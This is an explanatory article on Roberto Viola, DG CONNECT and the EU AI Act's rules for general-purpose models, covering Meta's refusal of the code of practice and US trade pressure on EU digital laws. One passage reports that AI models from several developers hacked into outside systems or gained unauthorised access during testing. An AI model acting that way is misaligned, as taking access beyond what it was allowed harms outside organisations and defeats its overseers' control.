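# Roberto Viola and the American critics of EU AI rules

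## Who is Roberto Viola, and which EU rules are in dispute?

Roberto Viola is the Italian civil servant who runs DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposes laws, which the European Parliament and member state governments then amend and adopt, and it enforces some of those laws itself. Viola's department drafted the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and now supervises the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Many of those companies are American. Since early 2025, Meta, other US technology firms and the Trump administration have objected to the AI Act and the EU's other digital laws, and Viola is in charge of much of what they object to.

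### A civil servant under a Commissioner

Viola is an engineer who became a regulator. His official biography, the European Commission's *Roberto Viola* (2025), lists a degree in electronic engineering, an MBA and fourteen years at the European Space Agency. In 1999 he moved to AGCOM, Italy's regulator for telecoms and media, which he managed as secretary-general from 2005 to 2012. He then joined DG CONNECT as deputy head and took over the department in 2015. He still held the post on 1 October 2026, when Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Tlc* quoted him on fibre networks.

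A director-general is the senior civil servant in a Commission department and holds no political office. The 27 Commissioners, known together as the College, make the political decisions. According to the Commission, its departments develop and carry out policy, law and funding programmes under them. A new College takes office every five years, but officials can stay on, and Viola is now serving under his third.

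Viola reports to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish politician. The European Commission's *Henna Virkkunen* gives her title as Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, and includes digital and frontier technologies in her portfolio. Tech sovereignty means reducing Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers of critical technology. Virkkunen speaks for the Commission politically on these laws. Viola's remarks in interviews and at conferences are good evidence of how the department thinks, but they do not commit the College of Commissioners to anything.

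The European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* says that its department DG CONNECT is responsible for enforcing the EU's rules for online platforms, digital markets and AI, and also commits the department to "European independence in strategic digital technologies". The officials who check whether American firms obey EU law therefore work alongside officials who fund European alternatives to those firms.

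The AI Office, the part of DG CONNECT that supervises general-purpose AI models, has the same double job. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, told the Washington think tank CSIS that three or four of its six units work on policy development and on funding research and innovation (*Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, 2025). A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff by July 2026 (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

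The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The AI Act defines any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, and the Commission holds the power to fine.

### What the AI Act requires of companies that build models

Much of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. (The digital omnibus, a package of proposals to simplify EU digital laws, has since led to a delay of the high-risk rules.) A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind chatbots are the familiar example. This is the chapter that matters most to a company like OpenAI, Google or Meta, and a provider works through it in roughly this order:

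1. The provider checks whether its model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's working test, set out in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, has two parts. Training must have used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the model must be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That much computing typically trains a model of about one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The test is only indicative, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions.

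2. The provider checks whether it is placing the model on the EU market. Offering it for download or through a cloud service counts, and so does building it into an app that people in the EU can use.

3. If both answers are yes, four basic duties follow, which the European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces from the law. The provider must keep technical documentation and hand it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data. And it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

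4. The provider checks whether the model belongs to the most powerful class, which the law calls models "with systemic risk". The law presumes this above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that its model does not belong in the class. If that fails, more duties apply, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*: testing the model, including by attacking it deliberately, assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its hardware against theft or intrusion.

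5. The provider shows that it complies. It can follow the code of practice, a voluntary document of July 2025, or convince the Commission that it meets the same duties some other way.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, but they must still meet the copyright policy and training summary requirements. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

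The law applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. An American company can avoid these duties only by keeping its model off the European market, and few large developers would want to give up that many customers.

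### Dates and fines

Providers of new models have had to comply with the rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to fine them for the first twelve months. During that time, the AI Office offered to help companies comply, particularly those that had signed the code of practice. The Commission began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, as its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

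When American firms and officials attacked the rules for general-purpose models during 2025, the duties in those rules either did not yet apply or carried no penalty. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists its powers as demanding information, gaining access to a model for evaluation, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines.

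The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A firm that takes in €100 billion a year could face a fine of up to €3 billion, even if only a small part of that revenue came from Europe.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently, supply misleading information, or refuse to let the Commission examine the model. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and it must take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

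### The two platform laws

American critics often attack the AI Act together with two other laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest digital platforms. Both laws apply to companies outside the EU, as the law firm Cooley points out, and DG CONNECT helps enforce them.

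The laws overlap in places. For example, the AI Office supervises AI systems that companies have built into the very large platforms and search engines designated under the DSA. But a complaint about how Brussels treats a social network's moderation, or about a competition fine on a search company, may have nothing to do with the duties of AI developers. Knowing which law a critic has in mind helps in judging whether a reply answers the criticism.

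### Viola's position outside the quarrel

Viola had been defending the AI Act for years before the Trump administration took up the issue. In April 2021, shortly after the Commission proposed the law, he and Sioli defended it in *European Commission: "Here lies the true strength of our AI Regulation"* (2021), an article in the Italian online magazine Agenda Digitale. They argued that less than 10 per cent of existing AI applications would fall under the law, and that those would face five requirements rather than a "profusion of rules". They also claimed that the rules would help business, because people buy more of a technology they trust, and because a startup that followed the EU's principles would gain an advantage abroad.

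Sioli and Viola gave no source for the 10 per cent figure and no evidence that regulation had raised demand in this way. Sioli was still using the figure in August 2025, telling CSIS that 90 per cent of the AI market was unregulated. Even if it is right, it does little to answer a company that develops large models, because it counts applications, and thousands of them can use a single general-purpose model. The 2021 article does not discuss such models.

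The two officials' comments about the United States read oddly now. They described an informal dialogue with Washington that they hoped to make formal soon, and called the American approach "not dissimilar" to their own, since both were based on risk. They eventually wanted global rules and hoped that Europe's would inspire others.

In September 2024, two months before Donald Trump won re-election, Viola still spoke of America as a partner. He told Romane Armangau of Euronews, in *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief*, about strong working relationships with AI safety offices abroad, particularly the American one, and about a coalition of like-minded countries. On what should happen next in Europe, he said, "I don't think additional AI regulation is needed," because the AI Act was already comprehensive and now had to be applied. He grouped the DSA and the DMA with it and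 named enforcement as the priority "for the time being".

Viola was proposing to stop adding laws, not to loosen existing ones, though that headline could be read as a concession to industry. A promise not to pass a second AI Act does not help a company that objects to the current one.

He went further at a Brussels conference held by DigitalEurope, a technology trade association. "No new regulation coming from DG Connect in the next five years," he said, according to Isabelle Roccia of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The remark probably dates from early 2025, since Roccia's undated account links it to the Commission's work programme for that year. She recorded "surprised gasps and doubtful smiles" in the audience.

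The doubters had a point, because in January 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Networks Act, a regulation on telecoms and connectivity, which DG CONNECT handles. Viola himself was promoting it as "our" act in October 2026, in the remarks that Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. Taken literally, the pledge lasted about a year. More charitably, Viola may have meant only that his department would not add to the overall burden, and the new act would reform and merge existing telecoms rules. In any case, he could not guarantee the pledge, because the College decides what the Commission proposes.

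By the autumn of 2025 his emphasis had shifted to investment. "Rules are not enough," he said on 2 October at a media-industry event in the European Parliament, as reported in Eunews' *Rules are not enough, we need public and private investment* (2025). He said public and private investors had to join forces, and Europe had to "play the game and not just be the referee" by training its own AI models and building the computing centres to run them. He was speaking about the future of journalism, so the remark is weak evidence of his views on AI policy in general. He still said that Europe must press on with implementing the AI Act in the short term. The threat he mentioned came from member states rather than Washington, and he was "very concerned" about them running ahead with their own national laws.

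## What did Meta and other US firms object to, and what answer did they get?

The main corporate dispute over the AI Act concerned the voluntary code of practice. The Act states model providers' duties broadly, so much depends on who fills in the detail. The Commission gave that job to independent experts, who started work in 2024. Nearly 1,400 participants joined the first round of drafting, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament.

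### The attack on the draft

As early as January 2025, eight digital-industry lobby groups complained to the Commission that the experts' draft contained political or legislative requirements with no basis in the Act, as Stieffatre (2025) reported in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*.

Joel Kaplan took up the argument at a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February. He had just become the company's head of global policy, and had earlier spent eight years in George W. Bush's administration. He said that European leaders were calling for a change of direction, and that the EU was responding with rules that "go beyond the AI Act in ways that are, frankly, unworkable". He told the audience that Meta would not sign the draft as it stood, according to Kroet in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*.

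Kaplan also complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", Stieffatre reported. Meta had an interest here, since it let outsiders download its Llama models and run them on their own machines. Google mostly keeps its best models on its own servers, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, objected to the draft too, calling it a "step in the wrong direction" that same month, according to Nover in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*.

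Kaplan was attacking the second draft, and the experts then wrote two more. The third, published in March, had 16 commitments on safety and security, according to the European Commission, while the final version has ten. Drafters can merge commitments, so the drop doesn't prove that the burden shrank. But Google later conceded that the final text "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals". The experts missed the legal deadline of 2 May, and the Commission published the code on 10 July, only 23 days before the duties took effect.

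"Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," Kaplan wrote on LinkedIn on 18 July, in a statement quoted in Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He said Meta would not sign the code because it introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

He also pointed to a letter in which the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. Meta shared their concern, he said, that over-reach would "throttle" the development of advanced models in Europe, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice*. The letter shows that the complaint was not only American. But it is weaker support for refusing the code, because it was about the law's timetable and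 complexity, and Mistral signed the code anyway. The Commission refused to pause the law's deadlines.

The Commission had already made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters of the code, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), but Meta's Kaplan rejected the whole document.

### Does the code go beyond the AI Act?

In the passages the press quoted, Kaplan does not name any measure that goes beyond the law. Readers can still check his claim, because each chapter of the code corresponds to particular duties in the Act.

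| Chapter | Duties in the Act | Providers concerned | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Article 53(1)(a) and (b): technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | All | 3 |
| Copyright | Article 53(1)(c): a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All | 5 |
| Safety and security | Article 55: testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents, protecting the model | Only those whose models have systemic risk | 32 |

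The code contains 40 measures, five of them on copyright, according to Marcelin and Apraxine. Oliver and Bommasani, the lead drafters of the transparency chapter, list three on transparency in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which leaves 32 on safety and security. The experts who wrote those 32 assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties.

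Copyright is a good place to test Kaplan's claim, since other American firms objected to that chapter as well. The duty in the Act is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and "in particular" to detect and respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining. This mostly concerns what goes into a model. Measure 1.4 of the code concerns what comes out. According to the chapter's text, which the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, reproduces on its website, a signatory commits to two things:

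- It will build in "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop the model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way.
- It will forbid infringing uses in its terms and conditions.

Both commitments apply even when another company has built the model into its own product.

Suppose a developer licenses its model to a firm that runs a homework app, and a pupil gets the app to print the full lyrics of a copyrighted song. On a narrow reading of the Act, the developer has met its obligations if it wrote a copyright policy and respected opt-outs when it collected its data. If it signed the code, it also had to take reasonable technical steps to prevent that output. On this reading, Kaplan is right that the code adds to the Act's requirements.

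But it seems to me more natural to read the words "in particular" as introducing an example of what the policy must cover, not as limiting it to opt-outs. A policy for complying with copyright law would be rather odd if it ignored infringing copies that the company's own model produces. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, found the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright" but thought its measure on outputs made sense. It objected instead to the measure on the machine-readable signals that rights holders use to opt out.

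Measure 1.4 does weigh more heavily on a company that gives its models away, because the company can't filter what a model produces once others have downloaded it, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. The code lets providers of open-source models warn users against infringement in the documentation instead of banning it in a contract, but they must still provide the technical safeguards.

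The safety chapter supports Kaplan's objection better. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to test them. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* shows that signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search for evaluators fails. The evaluators need enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. They also need adequate access, which can include a version of the model with its safeguards largely removed. These requirements give some basis to Walker's later warnings about trade secrets and slow approvals, although the evaluators must agree to protect confidential information.

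Even so, the chapter leaves companies a lot of freedom. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so long as they set the thresholds in advance. CSET also judges that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". This is different from Kaplan's charge, because a law can require more than companies already do. Those practices were also limited, and CSET cites a finding that fewer than half of the firms reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

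Kaplan can argue that some measures go beyond the letter of the Act, but "far beyond" is harder to defend, at least without naming them.

His argument about legal uncertainty also has some merit. The copyright chapter states that following the code does not amount to complying with copyright law. A signatory must still check its practices against each member state's rules, and may be liable if it gets them wrong. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at the firm William Fry thought the final code left key questions unanswered. But Meta can't avoid this uncertainty by refusing to sign, because the same copyright law applies either way, and without the code it has only the Act's broader wording to go by.

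### What a company gains by signing

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises that companies that sign the code will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance some other way. Signatories also get a seat on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code.

Until European harmonised standards supplement the code in a few years, providers may "rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but signing it does not give them immunity. Article 53 reserves the "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company complies with the law, for companies that follow those formal technical standards. CSET overstates the benefit of signing when it says that signatories receive this presumption.

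A company that refuses must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses. The Commission suggests the company could do this with a gap analysis comparing its measures with those in the code. It also warns that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

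Meta's complaint is strongest on how the Commission uses the code. A voluntary code cannot legally add to the Act, but in practice the Commission uses it as a benchmark for everyone, so Meta may have to explain, measure by measure, how its own practices compare with a code it rejected.

### Who signed, and did they have a choice?

The Commission confirmed the code as an official compliance tool on 1 August 2025 and named the first signatories. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Bertuzzi added that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

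The American signatories varied widely in their enthusiasm. Anthropic said the code advanced principles it had long supported. OpenAI presented its signature as a commitment to European customers. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google welcomed the improvements but remained concerned that "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to Stieffatre in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, and must now show by other means that it meets the copyright and transparency duties.

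In September 2026 Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories. The list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, and a separate entry for xAI, which had signed only one chapter.

On 30 July 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said American companies were being forced to sign the EU's AI code to get access to the EU market. He called the process "unfortunate" and blamed last-minute tactics by Brussels to make up for an inadequate law, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*. The strong rebuttal Bertuzzi reported came from a former EU policymaker, not a serving Commission official.

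Kratsios was wrong about the condition for market access. A company must comply with the Act to sell in Europe, but it doesn't have to sign the code, and Meta and xAI both used that freedom. He had a stronger case if he meant that companies were under pressure to sign, since a firm that expects more questions and possibly larger fines if it refuses has a good reason to sign something it dislikes. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) is more favourable to Brussels, reporting that many technology companies protested but then signed rather than risk non-compliance or damage to their reputation.

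Perhaps no redraft of the code would have won Meta over. When the law firm Hogan Lovells asked Ania Helseth for Meta's position on the code, she began with the Act itself, calling it "a little bit outdated" and its rules for general-purpose models perhaps premature. The experts drafting the code could not fix those problems, because only the EU's legislators can change the Act.

### The first information requests

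Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine. The Commission publicly confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies.

The Commission asked them mainly about copyright and safety. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had ignored informal questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor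 a model after release.

Those questions followed a summer of alarming incidents. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models had hacked into a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic admitted its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Meta's models were also involved in hacking incidents, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

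Such a request is not an accusation. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

Whether Meta received a request is not public. Virkkunen named no recipients, and Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked. By the Commission's own account of how it treats companies that refuse the code, Meta's refusal made a request more likely, but the pattern so far doesn't suggest that the Commission is singling out Meta. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported the Commission's known follow-up questions, which went to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Signing has not spared those two firms detailed scrutiny, though their incidents would probably have drawn it anyway.

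Meta must still comply with the Act without the code, but has until August 2027 to do so for its older models.

### Viola's silence on Meta

Viola's department handles all of this, and he had a good opportunity to discuss it with American business on 30 September 2025, some ten weeks after Kaplan's refusal. He spoke that day at the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents American companies in Brussels. Jeremy Rollison of Microsoft, who chairs the chamber's digital economy committee, moderated the discussion.

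The subject was how to simplify EU digital law. AmCham EU's *Shaping the future of Europe's digital landscape* (2025) lists business calls for legal certainty, streamlined compliance and consistent enforcement. Legal certainty was also one of Kaplan's themes. But the account is a single paragraph that quotes nobody, mentions neither Meta nor the code, and doesn't record Viola's reply. It is evidence only that he was willing to hear American companies' complaints.

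Viola has no recorded comment on Meta's refusal. In July 2025, the EU answered that companies that did not sign would have to demonstrate compliance another way, as ITPro reported in *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. When enforcement began a year later, Virkkunen and the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier made the public statements. "We are ready to take all necessary steps," Virkkunen wrote, to make companies meet their obligations.

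## What did the Trump administration demand, and how did Brussels reply?

On 11 February 2025, a week after Joel Kaplan first attacked the draft code, US Vice President JD Vance made a broader complaint at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of political leaders and technology executives. He told them he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

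### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance compared AI to the steam engine and warned that this new industrial revolution would "never come to pass" if overregulation stopped innovators from taking risks. He attributed America's lead to its "open regulatory environment" and cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, with more than half of it probably going to the United States. He said other countries were welcome to copy the model. He also told leaders to be suspicious of big companies that ask for safety rules, saying they often want to protect their own position.

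Vance then made a threat, saying he had heard that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that".

He criticized two EU laws, the DSA and the GDPR. He said the DSA made platforms police "so-called misinformation", and that protecting a child from a predator online was very different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion the government dislikes. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, he said small firms had to pay endless compliance costs or risk massive fines, and that some blocked European users instead.

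Vance clearly had European AI regulation in mind, since he asked Europeans for rules that foster AI instead of strangling it, but he never mentioned the AI Act or objected to any particular duty it imposes.

His general arguments also apply unevenly to the Act. The investment figure is weak evidence about regulation, because by Vance's own account America also has the chip designers and the rest of the supply chain. His suspicion of incumbents is a better argument against the GDPR than against the Act's safety duties, which apply only to the most powerful models. The startups and graduate students he wanted to protect will rarely train one of those. They could more easily fall under the four basic duties, which have a much lower threshold.

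Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, replied at the summit that AI had to be safe and that the public had to be able to trust it, though she promised to cut red tape as well (De Ruiter, 2025, *US Vice President JD Vance challenges Europe's 'excessive regulation' of AI*). More than 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on responsible AI, but the United States did not. Viola has no reply to Vance on record.

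### How the complaint became a trade dispute

Ten days after the speech, Trump sent his trade officials the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025). He promised tariffs whenever a foreign government put a "discriminatory, disproportionate" burden on American companies, or one designed to transfer their money or intellectual property abroad. Any one of these is enough, so a rule that treats every company alike could still bring tariffs if Trump thought it disproportionate.

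Much of the memorandum concerns digital services taxes, which national governments levy and the Commission cannot repeal. It does not mention AI, but Trump told officials to look for rules that could make a US company "jeopardize its intellectual property", a concern similar to the one about trade secrets that Google raised when it signed the code. He also asked for a process through which American businesses could report foreign rules that hurt them.

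In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA. In a statement on Meta's website, Kaplan said the fine was a smaller problem than being forced to change the company's business model, which he argued "effectively imposes a multi-billion-dollar tariff".

Kaplan's comparison to a tariff is loose, because a tariff is a tax on imports but not on domestic goods, and Meta pays the EU nothing when it earns less from advertising. Regulation can still keep foreign firms out as well as a tax can if it spares their local rivals, which trade negotiators call a non-tariff barrier. So the comparison depends on Kaplan's other claim, that the Commission lets Chinese and European companies "operate under different standards". He gave no example, and the DMA also binds ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, which the Commission designated in 2023.

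The comparison made political sense, though, because tariffs gave Trump leverage. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lobbied the White House to include EU tech rules in the trade talks, according to an AFP report on Terra Daily.

The Commission tried to keep the EU's digital rules out of the trade talks. In early July Virkkunen told POLITICO that the DSA, the DMA and the EU's AI rules were "not part of the trade negotiations from our side", according to an article that a blog reposted as *July 31, 2025* (2025). The two sides reached a trade deal later that month. On 21 August Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that the digital laws had been "kept out of the trade talks".

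Brussels Signal (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the Americans wanted to include the EU laws as non-tariff barriers, and that the disagreement helped to delay the joint statement. Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) reports that in December the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the deal contained language about "no discrimination against US digital actors". Such a promise doesn't oblige the EU to change laws it considers fair, but Washington can cite it when it disagrees.

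### Trump's threat and Lutnick's offer

Four days after Šefčovič's assurance, Trump wrote on Truth Social that digital taxes, "Digital Services Legislation, and Digital Markets Regulations" were all designed to harm or discriminate against American technology (Butler, 2025, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*). He threatened countries that kept them with "substantial additional Tariffs" and limits on exports of American chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes on US tech*. He named no country, but his wording closely matches the titles of the DSA and the DMA.

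Sources told Reuters that the administration was also considering sanctions on people in Viola's line of work, namely EU or national officials responsible for the DSA, according to FBC News' *Trump threatens more tariffs for countries with digital taxes* (2025).

In Congress, the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Republican Jim Jordan, published reports that attack the DSA as a threat to free speech. The reports concern what platforms take down, not the duties of companies that develop AI models. According to Hughes (2025), in *US House Republicans highlight productive digital trade talks with EU*, Jordan also led a delegation to Europe in July 2025 that said it saw progress in talks about the DSA and the DMA.

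Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick visited Brussels with Greer on 24 November, when European steel and aluminium faced a 50 per cent US tariff. He told Bloomberg Television that if the EU changed its digital rules, "we will come up with a cool steel and aluminum deal" (Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)).

It is unclear how much Lutnick was asking for. Bloomberg described the request as rolling back the rules. Euronews (2025) reported that he asked only for a "more balanced" application to American companies, not for the rules' removal, and the Commerce Department also used the phrase "balanced approach" in its own account. Trump had demanded in August that countries remove such rules altogether. The difference is large for a Commission official, because the Commission can decide by itself to enforce a law more gently, but repealing one requires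 the Parliament and the member states.

Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, refused either way, saying the digital rulebook "is not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Within about two weeks the Commission had fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the DSA, so it was still enforcing at least that law.

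Little of this campaign was about the AI Act. Ifri (2026), a French think tank, describes it as a drive for deregulation that cites stifled innovation, rivalry with China and "censorship". The censorship charge has little to do with whether developers should document their models or test them for dangerous capabilities. The administration's most specific criticism of the AI rules remained Michael Kratsios's complaint about the code of practice.

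### The August briefing and Viola's trip to America

A few days after Trump's August post, reporters in Brussels asked the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier what it was doing about the threat. He called the censorship allegations "nonsense", according to the Commission's recording of the briefing. He said the DSA lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove their posts, and that 35 per cent of the challenged removals by TikTok and Meta in late 2024 had turned out to be unjustified. That is a decent answer to Vance, because it shows that the law restores speech as well as removing it. But the figure doesn't measure how much lawful speech platforms take down to avoid trouble with regulators.

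Regnier also said that the Commission would protect its "independent and sovereign right to legislate in the digital sector". This is a claim of regulatory sovereignty, meaning that the EU alone decides the rules for its own market. Having that right doesn't guarantee that the rules are fair. The United States also has a sovereign right to set tariffs, so both sides can act within their rights and still have a trade war.

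One reporter asked why Virkkunen hadn't answered Trump herself. Some hours after his post, she had posted a message on Instagram for International Dog Day. Regnier replied that one can talk a lot and do little, or stay silent and act when necessary, and that Virkkunen did the latter. The Commission was presenting silence as a deliberate choice, which may help explain why its senior civil servant for digital policy said so little in public.

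To show that contacts with Washington were constant, Regnier mentioned in this exchange that Viola, the director-general of DG CONNECT, had also travelled to the US. When a reporter took this to mean that Viola was about to go, Regnier said that the travel had already taken place and that Virkkunen and Viola had met "most of the CEOs of these major American tech companies".

He gave no date, and did not say which meetings Viola attended or what he told anyone there. The description fits Virkkunen's visit of May 2025. Her itinerary, in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen in the United States for high-level meetings*, included meetings with the heads of Salesforce, Apple, Google and Anthropic, and she also met Zuckerberg. Viola may have gone with her, but Regnier did not say whether they travelled together. The trip shows that Viola took part in the talks with American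 companies, but not what he argued in them.

Other officials handled the written replies too. When Jan Penfrat of the digital rights group EDRi asked whether DMA enforcement had become part of the trade talks, a director from DG CONNECT and another from the competition department answered on behalf of Virkkunen and Ribera (European Commission, *Response to concern over US influence on DMA enforcement*, 2025).

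### Do the rules discriminate against American companies?

Trump had just said that the Commission discriminates against US companies by design. Regnier told the reporters he was "firmly convinced" that it does not. A year later ITIF, a Washington think tank, published a more careful version of the American complaint. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that American firms carry most of the AI Act's burden because they supply most of what it regulates. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably passed the threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots get more than 95 per cent of Europe's chatbot traffic.

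These figures don't contradict Regnier. Suppose a city requires sprinklers in every restaurant with more than 200 seats, and one chain owns nine of the ten restaurants that size. The chain will buy nine of the ten sprinkler systems, but the rule treats it the same as the owner of the tenth restaurant. Now suppose the council picked 200 seats to exempt the mayor's brother, whose 190-seat restaurant is just as likely to burn down. The chain would then have a real grievance, even though the text of the rule is the same.

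Trade law recognises the second kind of case. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a government can treat foreign and domestic suppliers identically on paper and still discriminate, if the rule gives domestic suppliers of a similar service a competitive advantage. Critics of the AI Act therefore need to show that it gives European suppliers such an advantage, not just which companies pay.

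Brussels could first point to the text of its AI rules, which bases the main duties on what a model can do and how much computing went into it. The rules do require companies based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but this costs a large company very little.

A threshold chosen to spare European models would be much more serious. The 10²⁵ threshold has applied to one European developer, so it doesn't exempt Europe altogether. But computing power is only a rough guide to risk. If a European model below the threshold matched the American ones in dangerous capabilities and the Commission declined to designate it, that would be good evidence of discrimination, but Nagrath gives no such example.

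The enforcement record could also provide evidence, for instance if the Commission fined an American company for something it tolerated in a European one. There is little to compare yet because enforcement is so recent, but DG CONNECT's dual role gives critics a fair reason to watch enforcement.

Nagrath's point about fines is stronger, since they are based on worldwide turnover, which includes business unrelated to AI. The 7 per cent ceiling she cites applies to banned uses of AI, while the ceiling for providers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent. But even 3 per cent of Microsoft's 2025 turnover of $281.7 billion is about $8.5 billion, or roughly two-thirds of the $13 billion a year in AI revenue that Microsoft was expecting at the start of 2025. Its AI revenue is surely higher now, but a fine based on total turnover would still be out of proportion to it.

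However, it penalises companies for being diversified. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so a fine on them would be more in proportion to their AI revenue. A European industrial group that trained its own large model would be in the same position as Microsoft.

Nagrath also argues that Chinese firms escape a comparable burden because their chatbots get just 0.03 per cent of the European market. They would owe the same duties if they gained more European users. Chatbot traffic doesn't count Chinese models that European companies download and run themselves, and the Act covers those too.

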